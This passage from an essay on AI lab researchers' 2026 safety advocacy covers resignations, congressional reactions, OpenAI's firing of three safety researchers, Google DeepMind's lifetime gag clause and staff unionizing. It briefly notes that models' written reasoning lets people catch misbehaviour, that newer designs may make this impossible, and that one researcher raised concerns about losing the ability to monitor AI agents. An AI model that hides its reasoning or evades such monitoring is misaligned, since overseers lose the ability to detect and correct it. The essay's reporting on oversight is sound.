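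Two of his colleagues supported him while staying at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models fairly low-risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote in a personal capacity that worry tends to increase with seniority. Both spoke as current employees, so working at an AI company doesn't always silence people. But both were senior safety researchers, so their example doesn't show that a junior engineer could safely write the same.

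Members of Congress responded within a day. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that Republican senator Ted Cruz called the thread "highly concerning". Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for an existing bipartisan bill on an AI kill switch. TRT Haber reports that three House Democrats, led by Sam Liccardo, asked the Speaker to cancel a planned recess until Congress had passed meaningful AI measures.

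Coxon probably did more to make the issue seem urgent than to change what politicians proposed. Cruz and Sanders were already working on legislation, and Lieu used the thread to promote a bill he already supported. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the resignation brought three senators from opposite sides together on one piece of legislation. This seems to conflict with IBTimes Australia, which describes Cruz and Sanders as working separately. Promises that senators make while 100 million people are reading about a subject also don't reliably predict their votes months later.

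### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had signed the July letter and had also been doing work much closer to policy. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the independent organization that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with executives and the board to get several companies to commit to keeping AI systems' reasoning understandable. People can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer designs may make this impossible.

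OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it fired them. Korbak says he was told it was because of how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers.

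OpenAI replied that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors. In the statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also declined to discuss the details.

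Outsiders can't tell who is right, for much the same reason that they couldn't tell whether Chicago dropped Edward Bemis for his lectures or his politics. A company has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets, even from an organization it has invited in. But if it keeps the evidence private, other employees have to guess what the three did wrong. The researchers wrote in their open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that they feared former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because cautious employees who don't know what is forbidden will also avoid saying things that are allowed.

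California's law might help these researchers only in part. Their jobs probably made them covered employees, and Korbak says he spent months raising concerns inside the company about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. He would still have to show reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law's rules, though not that he was right. The law may not protect conversations with METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

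### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In Britain, the restrictions could continue after an employee left. On 21 October the research engineer Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over its work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract barred her for life from criticizing Google. Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also resigned over military work, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. Both had signed the July letter, though they resigned over a different issue.

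According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, other staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company wouldn't enforce it against people who left. Google also removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts but didn't amend existing ones.

British law already voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. A general argument that Google shouldn't do military work may not qualify. Even an unenforceable clause can keep an employee quiet, because she has to trust her reading of the law enough to risk a dispute with one of the world's richest companies. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one staff member thought intimidation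 was the purpose.

### Influence over employers, and a role in policy

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) makes the strongest case that researchers gained real influence in 2026. Companies had offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave those researchers enormous leverage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees say they also helped push the company towards working with state legislators. OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California.

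Part of this account relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI says its policy positions follow from how fast its technology is advancing. Its executives also had other reasons to change course, since voters were turning against AI and a company that expects regulation may prefer to help write it. The cancelled donation is the clearest sign of staff influence, because researchers had openly attacked the group, but Brockman may have had several motives.

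Influence over an employer is still different from a role in public policy. The July signers asked for tools to pace AI development, but other people will decide what those tools are. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked federal bill that he says Anthropic was quietly circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single federal court that the risk was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin criticizes the draft, though some Anthropic researchers may well support it. A detail like the 45-day limit could determine whether the government can slow anything down, and we can't tell from the letter what its signers think of it.

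Most signers therefore endorsed a policy position without taking on a policy role, and then presumably went back to technical work. Company policy teams deal with Washington in the meantime, so this is closer to division of labour than to withdrawal. The atomic scientists, by contrast, took turns in Washington and argued with members of Congress over the wording of a bill. Korbak and Balesni did have policy roles in this fuller sense. One helped an outside investigator establish what had happened, and the other negotiated an agreement between companies. They needed their employer's permission to do this work, and lost the roles when they lost their jobs.

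Researchers could depend less on that permission if they organized. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognized union. Staff could demand whistleblower protections or better-staffed safety teams on these grounds. If executives said a rival would build a less monitorable system anyway, organized staff at both companies could refuse to build it. However, the law doesn't protect supervisors in the same way, which could exclude some of the most influential senior scientists.

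The essay also argues that legal protection hardly matters while good researchers are nearly irreplaceable. The dismissals at OpenAI cast doubt on this, since the company parted with three specialists in a small field and accepted the bad publicity. Scarcity protects a large group that leaves together much better than it protects individuals, and the scarcity may not last. According to the July letter, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and a company that can do this will have less reason to fear losing its researchers.
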